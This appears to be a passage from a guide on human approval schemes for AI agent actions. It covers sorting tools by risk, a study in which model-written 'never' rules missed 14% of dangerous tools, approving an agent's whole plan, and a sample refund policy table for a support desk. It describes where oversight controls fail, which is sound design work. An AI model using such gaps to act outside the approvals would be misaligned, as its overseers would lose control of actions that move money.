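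Approval by risk sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order, in which rules that block dangerous actions come first, then rules that permit low-risk ones, and a person decides whatever remains. This lets one scheme cover every tool and saves people's attention for the most harmful mistakes, but it fails if the sorting is wrong. Yan had a model sort tools from their names, descriptions and schemas, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. These rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

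A person can also approve a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Approving the whole plan reduces interruptions, but somebody still has to check that the agent's calls match it.

The support desk has only three tools, so the company can sort them by risk itself and then write rules for the arguments passed to the tool that moves money.

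| Action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read an invoice that belongs to the logged-in customer | Automatic |
| Refund up to £20 on such an invoice, with no more than £20 refunded that month | Automatic |
| Any other refund on such an invoice, up to £100 | A person decides |
| Refund over £100, or on anybody else's invoice | Refused |

The amounts are business decisions, and the company should start low and raise them once it has seen the results. It should also replace "person" in the record's approval field with the name and version of this policy, because some refunds no longer go to a person for approval.
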